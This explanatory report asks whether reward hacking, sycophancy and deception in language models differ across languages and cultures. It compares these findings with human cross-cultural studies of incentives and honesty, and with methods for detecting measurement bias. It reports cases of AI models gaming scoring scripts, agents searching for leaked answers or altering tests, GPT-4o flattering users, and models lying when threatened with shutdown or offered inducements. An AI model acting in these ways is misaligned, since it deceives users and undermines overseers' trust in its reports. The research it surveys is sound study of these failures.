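# Do reward hacking, sycophancy and deception in language models change with language and culture?

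## What does it mean for misbehaviour to be driven by incentives, and to transfer?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to how probable it is given the text so far. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models, and so do agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. Models sometimes misbehave because their training rewarded the behaviour, or because the prompt (the text a user or developer gives them) makes it advantageous. Reward hacking, sycophancy and deception are the best-known forms of this incentive-driven misbehaviour. Researchers have mostly tested for it in English, although people use the models in many languages. Whether the results hold in other languages depends on where the incentive comes from and on what one expects to transfer.

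### How a model learns, and what each stage can reward by mistake

In the pre-training stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the aim as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This sum doesn't measure truth, so if a popular misconception is the likeliest way to finish a sentence, a model that repeats it scores better than one that corrects it. The amount of training text also differs between languages, and a language with little of it is called a low-resource language.

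The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate examples of good responses to prompts. The model learns to follow instructions, but it also picks up any faults in the examples.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the standard method for the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses. Developers train a reward model on those judgments, then use its scores to train the language model. In the most common version, the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

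Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when raters favour agreement. In their idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward score and β is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a user states something false, and raters prefer a reply that agrees over one that corrects the user 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point gap in reward. A model that began by agreeing half the time would agree 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Strong optimisation can therefore make the model agree more often than the raters preferred agreement.

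Shapira and colleagues took prompts containing a user's mistaken belief, sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then drew several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Sycophancy rose with the number of draws on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and fell on the others. Preference training can thus increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the raters and the reward model. Raters' tastes may differ between cultures, and a reward model may score some languages less accurately than others.

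Many developers add a further training stage for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, where an automatic test supplies the reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that in software tasks the test checks only the final state of the code. An agent can therefore earn the reward by finding the original human fix or by altering the tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment that contained no answers. Nearly every model still searched for one, first in the project's history and then across the file system. Gui infers from the finished models' behaviour that they had learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers.

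Comparing models before and after this kind of training gives more direct evidence. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four such pairs in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In every pair, the later model exploited flawed scoring more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in other settings.

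### Reward hacking, sycophancy and deception

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, without doing what was intended. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model had to complete several tasks, each described in its own file, but one file was empty. The scoring script checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for exploits during training and "specification gaming" for exploits by a finished model, but the definition above covers both.

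Sycophancy means agreeing with or giving in to a user against the facts or the model's own earlier answer. For example, a model answers a factual question correctly, the user says the answer seems wrong and asks whether the model is sure, and the model switches to a wrong answer.

Deception means leading someone to believe something that the model has reason to regard as false. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to download a file, receives a message that the file does not exist, and reports a successful download. Without that message, the false report could be an honest mistake rather than deception. The definition leaves open whether a model has intentions in the human sense. Scheming is a more elaborate behaviour, in which a model covertly pursues an aim while appearing to follow instructions.

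These categories overlap. The invented summary was a reward hack, and it would also have deceived anyone who relied on it. Two studies can therefore label the same behaviour differently. If one tested English and the other Chinese, the different labels could be mistaken for a difference between the languages.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-documented case, OpenAI's training rewarded the wrong thing. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it started to restore the earlier version, which took about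 24 hours.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down often marks a real fault, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

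OpenAI released the new version even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The standard evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. User approval was a poor safeguard here because the training had partly rewarded the model for winning it.

The case is limited as evidence because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed on its own. Neither statement gives rates of sycophancy before and after the update, or separates users by language or country, although OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, "across every culture and context", and acknowledged that one default personality could not suit them all.

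### Incentives in training and incentives in the prompt

The thumbs signal was a training incentive. It changed the model's parameters, so it affected every later conversation. A prompt incentive is a promise, a threat or a statement of what is at stake, written into the text the model receives. It doesn't change the parameters and works only while it remains in the conversation.

A guessing game isolates the effect of an incentive in the prompt. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose an object from a short list and answer yes-or-no questions about it. They then copied the conversation into parallel versions, each asking about a different remaining object. An honest model would say yes in exactly one version, so a model that said no in all of them had denied its own choice. No model did this when the prompt contained only the rules of the game.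 Adding a sentence that said the model would be shut down if it lost raised the rate to 42.00% for Qwen-3-235B and 26.72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o stayed at zero. Merely defining what counted as losing produced rates of at most 1.28%.

Newer models also respond to such cues. Xu and colleagues wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt contained an inducement, such as a promised benefit, a threatened penalty or a gap in oversight. Across nine models and three families of tasks, the inducements raised the deception rate by an average of 41.64 percentage points. On long tasks, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3.09% to 99.64%, so a model that rarely deceives under neutral conditions may still do so often when the prompt contains an inducement.

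However, adding inducements can reduce deception. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a single incentive, it deceived in 58.7% of cases. When they added pressure, conflict and opportunity, deception fell to 19.3% and open refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suggest that the combination made the manipulation obvious. Wording that seems blatant in one language may seem routine in another, so a translated incentive may differ in strength from the original.

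Training also shapes how a model reacts to incentives in the prompt, such as a promise or a threat. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that the original model deceived 51% of the time under a prompt incentive. Further training aimed at honesty lowered the rate to 40%, and no other form of training made a statistically clear difference. Training in the opposite direction, towards business goals, produced no clear increase. At that scale of training, most of the prompt incentive's effect remained.

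### Prompt language and cultural framing

Prompt language is the language the user writes in. Cultural framing is the set of cues about country, status, manners or values, which can vary while the language stays the same. A user writing in English might be a student in Chicago or a senior professor in Seoul who expects deference. If the model defers more often to the professor, the framing is the cause, since both users wrote in English.

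Translating a prompt tends to change its politeness as well as its language. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, put pressure on models in six languages, in one condition by telling the model, "It means a lot to me that you reconsider." The English sentence leaves the relationship between the speakers open, but a Japanese translator has to choose a level of politeness, which conveys information about status. A gap between the English and Japanese results could come from the language, the politeness, or both. To separate them, an experimenter needs to vary each while holding the other fixed.

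### Three senses of transfer

"Transfer" can mean that a model misbehaves equally often in two languages (equal rates), that an incentive changes its behaviour by the same amount in both (equal incentive effects), or that a behaviour trained in one language appears in another (spread of trained behaviour). Each of these claims needs its own experiment.

Equal rates are the simplest to test: put the same questions in each language and count. Equal incentive effects require two conditions in each language. Let p(L, incentive) be the rate of misbehaviour in language L when the prompt contains an incentive, and p(L, no incentive) the rate when it does not, with all else held fixed. The incentive effect is

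D(L) = p(L, incentive) − p(L, no incentive)

and transfer in this sense means that D is equal across languages. The invented figures below show how the two claims come apart.

| Language | No incentive | Incentive | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| B | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| C | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

The incentive has the same effect in A and B, although B has more misbehaviour both with and without it. The incentive has no effect in C, but a test run only with the incentive present would not distinguish C from A.

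Researchers already use this kind of difference in studies that don't compare languages. Xu and colleagues' main measure is D under another name. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues apply the same idea to a customer-service model that should invite every customer to rate it. They subtract the share of friendly customers who get no invitation from the share of angry customers who get none.

A high starting rate limits how large D can be. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models present impossible software requests as achievable after recognising that they are impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 90.8% of cases with no inducement, so a reward could have added at most 9.2 percentage points. Whether two effects are equal also depends on the scale used. In the table, A and B have the same D, but the odds of misbehaviour rise by a factor of 3.9 in A and 2.3 in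 B.

The other difficulty is noise. With 100 independent answers per condition and rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points for a single rate, 14 for the gap between two languages' rates, and 20 for the gap between two values of D. Using the same questions in every condition usually narrows these margins, but a study large enough to compare rates may still be too small to compare incentive effects.

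To test whether a trained behaviour transfers between languages, a researcher could train a model to exploit faulty tests using only English examples, and measure how often it does so in Swahili before and after the training. Comparing rates across languages in finished models is not enough, because equal rates in English and Swahili could come from separate training in each language.

Most published multilingual studies measure only whether misbehaviour is equally common across languages. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covered 38 languages and recorded how often each model assigned a higher probability to a response endorsing the user's view than to one that did not. It had no matching condition in which the user expressed no view. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) averaged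 a judge model's scores for scheming in six languages, but also did not compare prompts with and without an incentive.

Liu and colleagues came closer by running neutral, reward and pressure prompts in both Chinese and English, but they reported the comparisons by prompt type and by language separately. Across both languages, deception of the kind just described occurred in 49.88% of neutral cases, 55.60% with a reward and 68.45% under pressure. Across the three conditions, it occurred in 57.14% of Chinese cases and 58.81% of English ones. The reward effect of 5.7 points is an average over the two languages, so the pooled figures are consistent with an effect of 5.7 points in each language, or of about 11 in one and zero in the other.

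Among the sycophancy studies, Pokharel and Agrawal's design comes closest to measuring D. They asked each question without pressure, then applied pressure and recorded whether the answer changed. This lets them isolate true sycophancy, where the model abandons an answer that was correct before the user pushed back. A stricter version would also repeat the question without pressure, because a model may change some of its answers simply from being asked again.

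## Do incentives work the same way on people in different cultures?

Just as much research on language models tests them only in English, much of psychology studies people from a narrow range of cultures. Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024) report in *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* that more than 90% of papers in leading psychology journals draw their participants only from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) cultures. About 12% of the world's people live in these cultures. Some researchers have tested incentives more widely, and a few of their experiments include at least two incentive conditions in each culture, which most multilingual studies of models do not.

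### Pay and persuasion in six countries

Medvedev and colleagues measured how much more work people do for extra pay than under a non-monetary condition, such as a message that other people worked hard. They call this difference the money advantage. It resembles the incentive effect D, but it is usually a percentage, and the comparison condition may also include a motivator.

Medvedev and colleagues began with data that the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope had published in 2018. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn as many times as they could in ten minutes. Everyone received $1. Some also earned a bonus that grew with the number of presses, while others read a message meant to motivate them. The team compared the 5,526 American workers with the 768 Indian ones. Thomas Talhelm, a member of the team, reported in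 Scientific American's *Cash Rewards Have Less Sway in Collectivistic Cultures* that pay was about 20% more effective than the psychological motivators in the US and 10% more effective in India. When the bonus went to the Red Cross instead of the worker, Americans pressed 14% less and Indians less than 1% less.

More of the Indian workers in these data may have used phones or had slow connections, which would have kept them from speeding up much for any reward. The team therefore designed a new task and allowed only laptops and desktop computers. Participants spent up to ten minutes judging whether images showed a building. They could stop after any block of ten images and keep their base pay, which was $1.30 in most of the studies. In the money condition, they earned another 5 cents for every ten images. In the flat-fee and social-norm conditions, they earned nothing more, but those in the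 social-norm condition read that many others had rated 160 images. Later studies changed the bonus and the conditions it was compared with.

| Groups compared | Money advantage, first group | Money advantage, second group | Alternative to the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and China | 109.5% | 19.9% | Flat fee or social norm |
| US and Mexico | 142.9% | 41.6% | Flat fee or social norm |
| US with raised pay and Mexico | 165.6% | 41.6% | Flat fee or social norm |
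| US and South Africa | 126.6% | 66.7% | Competition or charity |
| US with raised pay and South Africa | 155.2% | 66.7% | Competition or charity |
| US and India, tiny bonus | 48.1% | 1.6% | Social norm |
| India: English and Hindi | 51.8% | 27.0% | Social norm |

The comparison of the UK with China shows a large gap, but the two groups were poorly matched. The British participants came from Prolific, a site where people sign up for paid studies, and the Chinese participants came from student networks and social media. The average age was 40 in the British group and 23 in the Chinese group, although the analysis controlled for age, gender and education. Both groups received the same sums at the exchange rate, but the money buys more in China.

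The next two studies recruited all their participants in Mexico, South Africa and the US from Prolific, and also accounted for differences in the value of money. To find payments of equal subjective value, the researchers let separate groups try the task briefly and asked how much they would need to be paid to complete it. They then paid a second American sample the higher rates these answers implied, which were $1.56 and 6 cents for the comparison with Mexico and $2.25 and 9 cents for the comparison with South Africa. Raising American pay widened the gap in both comparisons. The difference between the US and South Africa at equal pay was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), but the team had registered its hypothesis and analysis in advance.

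Much of the difference seems to come from how people behave without a bonus. In the study that included Mexico, over half of the Americans without a bonus quit at the first opportunity, while over 90% of the Mexicans carried on. A person who already works for most of the ten minutes can't work much longer in response to a bonus, just as a high starting rate limits D in a model. The smaller money advantage in Mexico is therefore poor evidence that Mexicans care less about money.

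Medvedev and colleagues attribute the pattern to norms about work. They argue that people in WEIRD cultures treat a job as a contract and do what it pays for. People elsewhere more often treat it as a relationship in which an employer may expect more than the contract states and return the favour later. Trust in the researchers is an alternative explanation, since a bonus motivates only people who expect to receive it. But Talhelm notes that participants in the more collectivist countries were more likely to agree that working hard could build a relationship with the researchers and lead to later earnings, which presupposes some trust.

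In the study that offered a bonus of one cent for every 20 images, the bonus raised American effort by about half compared with the social norm but hardly changed Indian effort. This suggests that pay can motivate people beyond its monetary value. The evidence is weaker than the Mexican and South African comparisons because the team recruited Americans and Indians on different sites and departed from its registered analysis.

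People can respond to money differently from how they talk about it. Medvedev and colleagues cite a survey in which new IT recruits in the US emphasized bonuses less than Chinese recruits did. They also cite an experiment in which paying students for better test scores improved results in the US but not in China.

### Changing only the language

Countries differ in income, schooling and much else besides culture, and researchers can't randomly assign people a nationality. In their last study, Medvedev and colleagues randomly assigned language instead. Through a Facebook group for people preparing for competitive job exams, they recruited 2,065 Indians who reported speaking both English and Hindi very well or fluently. They randomly assigned each person to take the whole survey, including the consent form, in one of the two languages, and to receive either a bonus of 5 rupees per ten images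 or the social-norm message. Everyone also received 150 rupees.

Participants in the English condition rated 51.8% more images for the bonus than for the social norm, compared with 27.0% more in the Hindi condition. The bonus's advantage over the social norm was 10.7 images larger in English (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 17.0). Participants in the English condition also agreed more strongly that they had done the task only for money. Of the seven questions about motives and impressions, only this one showed a statistically clear difference between the languages.

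This is the closest human parallel to translating a model's prompt. Random assignment made the two groups alike, on average, in upbringing, income and other background traits. Both groups lived in the same country and were paid in rupees. The researchers changed the language of the text and measured how the effect of an incentive changed with it, much as an experimenter might run the same pair of prompts on one model in English and in Hindi.

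The design isolates the effect of the language but doesn't show why the language has that effect. *The Money Advantage is Stronger in WEIRD Cultures*, the team's plain-language summary, describes the study as an attempt to come as close as possible to randomly assigning culture. The researchers are more careful in the paper itself, where they note that English is the main language of higher education in India and carries prestige, so it may bring to mind professional life and achievement. It may also lead people to compare themselves with native speakers. An Indian reading English instructions may therefore be thinking of an Indian office or exam hall rather than of America.

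The experiment also had no flat-fee condition. If the social-norm message worked better in Hindi than in English, the money advantage would shrink even if the bonus worked equally well in both languages. The earlier studies did include a flat fee, and the bonus added about 45 more images in the UK than in China, and about 10 more in the US than in Mexico. Those gaps are closer to a difference in D. A similar test in English and Hindi would need a third group that received neither the bonus nor the message. The English and Hindi texts would also have to match in meaning and force, which is a separate measurement problem.

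Language does not account for all the differences between countries. The South Africans and Americans both did the study in English, as did both groups in the study with the tiny bonus, but the money advantage still differed between countries.

### Lincoln Electric's pay system abroad

A ten-minute task doesn't involve labour law, unions or managers. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, had to deal with all three when it tried to use its pay system abroad.

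*Lincoln Electric in China* (Björkman and Galunic, 1999) describes the company's incentive system. Most production workers in Cleveland, where the company has its headquarters, earn a fixed amount for each piece they make. The company sets the rate so that an average worker earns about the local wage for a similar job, and changes it only if the production method changes, so workers who speed up keep the extra earnings. Piece rates also reward rushed, careless work, so workers must redo faulty pieces in their own time. An annual bonus depends on output, quality, dependability, and ideas and cooperation. Between 1934 and 1988 it ranged from 40% to 100% of base pay. A 1985 study estimated that the American plants were 2.5 to 3 times as productive as similar factories.

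From 1986 the company spent about $325 million on foreign expansion, mostly on 19 acquisitions. In 1992 it made its first loss. By 1994 only the plants in the US, Canada, Mexico, Australia and France used both piecework and the bonus. Donald Hastings, who became chief executive in 1992, later wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that the company's leaders, himself included, "had grown overconfident in the company's abilities and systems" (quoted by Björkman and Galunic). They had assumed that they could transfer the incentive system and its culture abroad and quickly build a similar workforce there.

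The failure of the American incentive abroad can't be attributed to culture alone, because several other things went wrong at the same time. Björkman and Galunic report that German law did not allow piecework and that strong unions were also an obstacle. The company had bought most of its new plants rather than built them, so it inherited workforces that already had their own habits and managers. A recession then cut demand, so new employees had little chance to see the large bonuses that made the system attractive in Cleveland.

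Lincoln Electric's *Form 10-K* (1994), its report to investors, attributes the closure of the German business to falling sales in a depressed market, and the end of production in Brazil and Venezuela to overcapacity in weak economies. Managers have reason to blame markets rather than themselves, so this explanation calls for some caution. But the financial figures show that the losses are a poor measure of how workers responded to the pay system. Restructuring charges made up $23.9 million of the $45.8 million loss in 1992. In 1993 they came to $40.9 million after tax, more than the entire net loss of $38.1 million.

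The Mexican plant is the best evidence against a purely cultural explanation. It had about 175 workers and a union when Lincoln bought it in 1990. The company took some workers and union officials to see the American factories, and two of the workers then agreed to try piecework with a guaranteed minimum income. Once these two began to earn more than their colleagues, others asked to join, and within two years the whole plant was on piecework. The French plant, which dated from 1955, also used the system.

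*Labor Market Institutions and Global Strategic Adaptation* (Siegel and Larson, 2009) examined Lincoln Electric's subsidiaries from 1996 to 2006. The company performed significantly better in countries whose labour laws favoured manufacturers and in those that allowed free use of both piecework and a discretionary bonus. Where the law was less favourable, the company overcame most of the disadvantage by adapting its methods. Law therefore explains much of the difference in performance between countries, although a country's laws may themselves reflect its culture.

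Selection matters too. About a quarter of Lincoln's new American employees left within three months, and those who stayed tended to stay for a long time, so the Cleveland workforce consisted largely of people who liked the system. The employees of a factory that Lincoln had just bought had not chosen that system, so comparing the two groups does not separate the effect of culture from the effect of self-selection.

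When the company opened a plant in Shanghai in 1998, it paid production workers ordinary salaries. Its managers disagreed about whether Chinese workers would welcome piecework. Jeffrey Kundrach, the plant's general manager, had a more practical reason to wait. The machines were new, so he expected to have to revise the rates as people learned to use them, and workers who saw a rate cut would stop trusting the system.

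### Honesty when lying pays

Experiments on honesty are closer to the subject of this report than those on effort and bonuses, because working harder for a bonus is not misbehaviour. In honesty experiments, people gain by misleading someone or by keeping what is not theirs.

Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, tested 2,568 students in 23 countries. Each student rolled a die twice in a cup, where nobody else could see it, and reported the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 paid that number of money units, adjusted to local purchasing power, and a report of 6 paid nothing. The researchers could not tell whether any one student had lied, but an honest group would claim 2.5 units on average, and a group in which everyone lied to get the highest payment would claim 5.

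They also calculated that people who bend the rule by reporting the better of their two rolls would claim 3.47 units on average. To compare societies, Gächter and Schulz built an index of rule-breaking from national data on corruption, the shadow economy and political rights in 2003. Students from countries with less rule-breaking claimed 3.17 units on average, and students from countries with more claimed 3.53. Every group claimed more than honest reporting would produce, and none came near the maximum.

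In countries with more rule-breaking, fewer students were fully honest. The estimated share who claimed the maximum whatever they rolled ranged from 0.3% to 38.3% across the groups, but it was unrelated to the index of national rule-breaking. The rule-breaking around people may therefore affect how far they bend a rule but not how many ignore it completely. The index dates from at least eight years before the experiment, so the students could not have caused the rule-breaking it measured. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of rule-breaking from the effects of everything else that differs between the 23 countries.

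Gächter and Schulz offered all the students the same payments, so they measured how dishonest each group was with an incentive present, but not D, which would have required a group with nothing to gain. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues varied the incentive by putting money in some "lost" wallets and not in others. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. An assistant would give the wallet to an employee at a bank, museum, hotel or similar place, ask the employee to take care of it and leave (Smithsonian Magazine, *People Are Surprisingly Honest About Returning Lost Wallets*). The researchers recorded whether the employee contacted the owner.

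Employees reported 51% of the wallets with money and 40% of those without, and the rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries, according to The Economist. Neither the public nor professional economists had predicted this. In three countries the researchers also tried a larger sum, about $94, and the reporting rate rose to 72%, according to Scientific American. The researchers suggest that people care about the owner and dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that these motives outweigh the financial gain (Taipei Times, 2019).

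Reporting rates differed greatly between countries, with Switzerland and Norway the highest and Peru, Morocco and China the lowest. Yet the effect of adding money stayed fairly close to 11 percentage points. Languages A and B in the table of invented figures also had unequal rates and equal incentive effects. A researcher who compared only the wallets with money would have found large national differences and could have wrongly concluded that temptation works differently in different countries.

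The country ranking may also partly reflect office habits. An employee who locked the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come back could be just as honest as one who contacted the owner, but would have counted as not reporting it. This would affect the ranking if that response is more common in some countries than in others.

### How much variation should one expect?

In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) measured how much psychological findings in general, not just those about incentives, vary from place to place. They repeated 28 published experiments, each in about half of 125 samples, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 effects appeared again in the original direction at the usual level of significance. Eleven varied between samples by more than chance would explain, but only one varied by even a moderate amount. Results depended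 more on which effect the researchers tested than on where they tested it, and they differed little between WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures.

This is a reason not to expect a cultural difference in every result. It does not contradict the findings on pay, because the 28 experiments were mostly about judgments and social attitudes, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five. Effects that are close to zero everywhere also cannot differ much from place to place. The median effect in the replications was 0.15 standard deviations, and most of the clear variation was among the larger effects.

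The project's samples averaged about 122 people, which limits what it could detect. In an experiment that divides 122 people into two equal groups, the 95% margin of error is about 0.36 standard deviations, more than twice the median effect. For the difference in effect between two such samples, it is about 0.50. The effect could therefore be twice as large in one country as in another without the project detecting it. Pooling the samples into WEIRD and less WEIRD groups gives much more precise averages, but it combines very different countries, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

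### From people to models

Across cultures, the direction of an incentive's effect on people has varied less than its size. Extra pay raised effort in all six countries that Medvedev and colleagues studied, although the tiny bonus made almost no difference in India. Almost everywhere, people were more likely to report a lost wallet if it contained money. The advantage of pay over other motivators varied several-fold between countries, and so did the share of fully honest students in the die-rolling experiment. In the wallet study, however, the size of the effect was also fairly stable. So how often people in a country behave honestly is a poor guide to how much an incentive will change their behaviour.

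We can't predict a language model's behaviour from these findings, because a model has no upbringing, wage or employer and can't spend a bonus promised in a prompt. The bilingual Indians learned what English and Hindi stand for by living with both, whereas a model's associations with Hindi come from its training, which may include little Hindi text and few judgments by Hindi-speaking raters. A model might still reproduce human patterns by imitating the people who wrote its training text. If so, offering a reward should change its behaviour more in English than in Hindi. But if its safety training were weaker in Hindi, a reward could have a larger effect in Hindi, for reasons unrelated to Indian culture.

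The methods of these studies are easier to apply to language models than the results. An experimenter can give a model the same task in each language with no incentive, with a reward and with an appeal to social norms, which includes the condition missing from the study in India. Researchers can also adapt the procedure for setting equal pay. Before comparing a threat or a promise in two languages, they can ask native speakers of each how strong it sounds and adjust the wording until the ratings match.

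## How can a real difference be told from a faulty comparison?

If a model gives in to mistaken users more often in Hindi than in English, it may be more sycophantic in Hindi, but the translator may also have made the Hindi user sound angrier, or the judge may have been stricter with the Hindi answers. Psychologists have long had this problem when comparing people. Van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment*, give the example of an international geography test that asks for the capital of Poland. Pupils in central Europe have an advantage over pupils in Australia, so the question is a fair test of that one fact but a poor measure of general geographical knowledge. A comparison is biased when differences in scores don't match differences in the trait being measured. The same test may be biased when comparing Germans with Japanese but not when comparing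 Germans with Danes.

### Construct, method and item bias

The psychologists Fons van de Vijver and Kwok Leung classified bias by its source. Construct bias occurs when the trait being measured consists of different things in different cultures. Van de Vijver and Tanzer's example is filial piety, or being a good son or daughter. In China this includes being ready to support one's elderly parents financially, which has little to do with the Western idea. A questionnaire based on the Western idea would miss part of the trait in China.

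Method bias comes from how researchers carry out a study, including whom they recruit, what materials they use and who asks the questions. In one experiment, Scottish and Zambian children sorted toy animals and vehicles equally well, but the Scottish children did better with photographs of the same toys. In another, British children were better at copying a pattern with pencil and paper, while Zambian children were better at copying it in wire, which many Zambian boys play with. A researcher who used only photographs or only paper would have underestimated the Zambian children. Similarly, a multiple-choice format that is common in a model's English training text may be rare in its Swahili text.

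A question has item bias, also called differential item functioning, if people from two groups who are equal on the trait still tend to answer it differently. The usual check is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure. The researcher groups people by total score, leaves out those who got none or all of the questions right, and compares how the two groups did on each question among people with the same total. If a question is harder for one group at most totals, it is probably biased. The procedure can't detect a fault that affects every question equally, because that fault would also affect the totals used to match people.

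### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing on the same scale in each group. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, express the idea with a factor equation. For person i in group g,

y(i, g) = ν(g) + λ(g) · η(i, g) + ε(i, g)

Here y is the person's answer to a question and η is the hidden trait, such as hostility to immigration. The loading λ is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept ν is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and ε is error.

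| Level of invariance | What is equal across groups | What one may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions reflect the same trait | No numbers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the trait varies with other things |
| Scalar | The loadings and the intercepts | Average levels of the trait |

To find out which level holds, researchers fit a series of increasingly strict models and check whether each fits the data much worse than the last. They commonly accept the stricter model if the comparative fit index, a measure of fit, falls by no more than about 0.01. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* applied this rule to Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples. Making the loadings equal lowered the index by at most 0.007, but making the intercepts equal as well lowered it by 0.023 to 0.061. The study could therefore compare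 correlations across the two groups, but could not confidently compare their average scores.

Van de Vijver and Tanzer compare metric invariance, which they call measurement unit equivalence, to the Kelvin and Celsius scales. A degree is the same size on both, so a rise of ten degrees is the same on either scale. But the zero points are 273 degrees apart, so a reading of 300 in Kelvin can't be compared directly with a reading of 27 in Celsius.

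Researchers can compare the effects of an incentive between languages if the loadings (λ) are equal, but to compare rates of misbehaviour they also need equal intercepts (ν). Suppose the average tendency to misbehave in a language is α, and an incentive raises it by δ. The average score is ν + λα without the incentive and ν + λ(α + δ) with it. The difference is λδ, which doesn't depend on the intercept.

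The intercept cancels only if the incentive doesn't change it. A judge who sees a bribe in the prompt may read the reply more suspiciously, and the bribe would then change the intercept as well as the behaviour. The equation is also only approximate for rates, which can't go below 0% or above 100%.

Surveys rarely achieve full invariance. Some methodologists accept partial invariance, in which at least two questions have equal loadings and intercepts, but Leitgöb and colleagues report conflicting evidence about whether this is enough. Formal tests are even harder to apply to language models. Each model would count as one respondent and each test of sycophancy as one question, so a study of eight models would have far too few respondents. For now, the levels of invariance are more useful as a guide to which claims a study can support.

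### Translated prompts

Many researchers check translations by back-translation. One person translates the text, another translates it back without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the result with the original. Van de Vijver and Tanzer give an example of an error this can miss. An English test asked where "a bird with webbed feet" was most likely to live. The Swedish version said "swimming feet", which gives away the answer. A back-translator would probably have written "webbed feet" again, hiding the error.

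In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr compared the problems flagged by back-translation with those that native speakers found in the translation itself. Back-translation caught some real problems, but it also raised some false alarms and missed many faults. It is especially poor at detecting changes in politeness. German has a formal and an informal word for "you", and both come back into English as "you", so back-translation won't show that a translator has changed the relationship between the speakers.

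Leitgöb and colleagues recommend a team method instead. Two translators work independently, then discuss their versions with a reviewer. Someone makes the final decisions, and the team records the reasons for them and tests the translation on people from the target group. The test matters because people can understand even a correct translation differently. When researchers asked people in five countries how proud they were of their country's social security system, many Mexicans thought the question was about public safety. In another survey, Americans and Canadians associated "civil disobedience" with violence, but people in Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Spain did not.

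A prompt that threatens to shut a model down carries the same risk. A translator might choose a verb for switching off a machine or one for closing a business, and either could be translated back into English as "shut down". If the model lied more in one language, the choice of verb could explain the difference.

Researchers can also adapt questions to each culture instead of translating them literally, for example by replacing an American tax form with an Indian one. This makes the task more natural, but the two versions may differ in difficulty. Van de Vijver and Tanzer say that researchers can compare average scores directly only if the translations are literal and there is no bias of any kind. With adapted tests, researchers can compare scores on the items that all versions share, or use statistical methods that link the versions through those items.

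### Judge models that score languages differently

Because having people read thousands of answers is expensive, many studies use another language model as the judge. The judge is part of the measurement, so it can introduce method bias. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested four judge models and four reward models on the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judges' average scores differed between languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest scores, and French and Italian some of the lowest.

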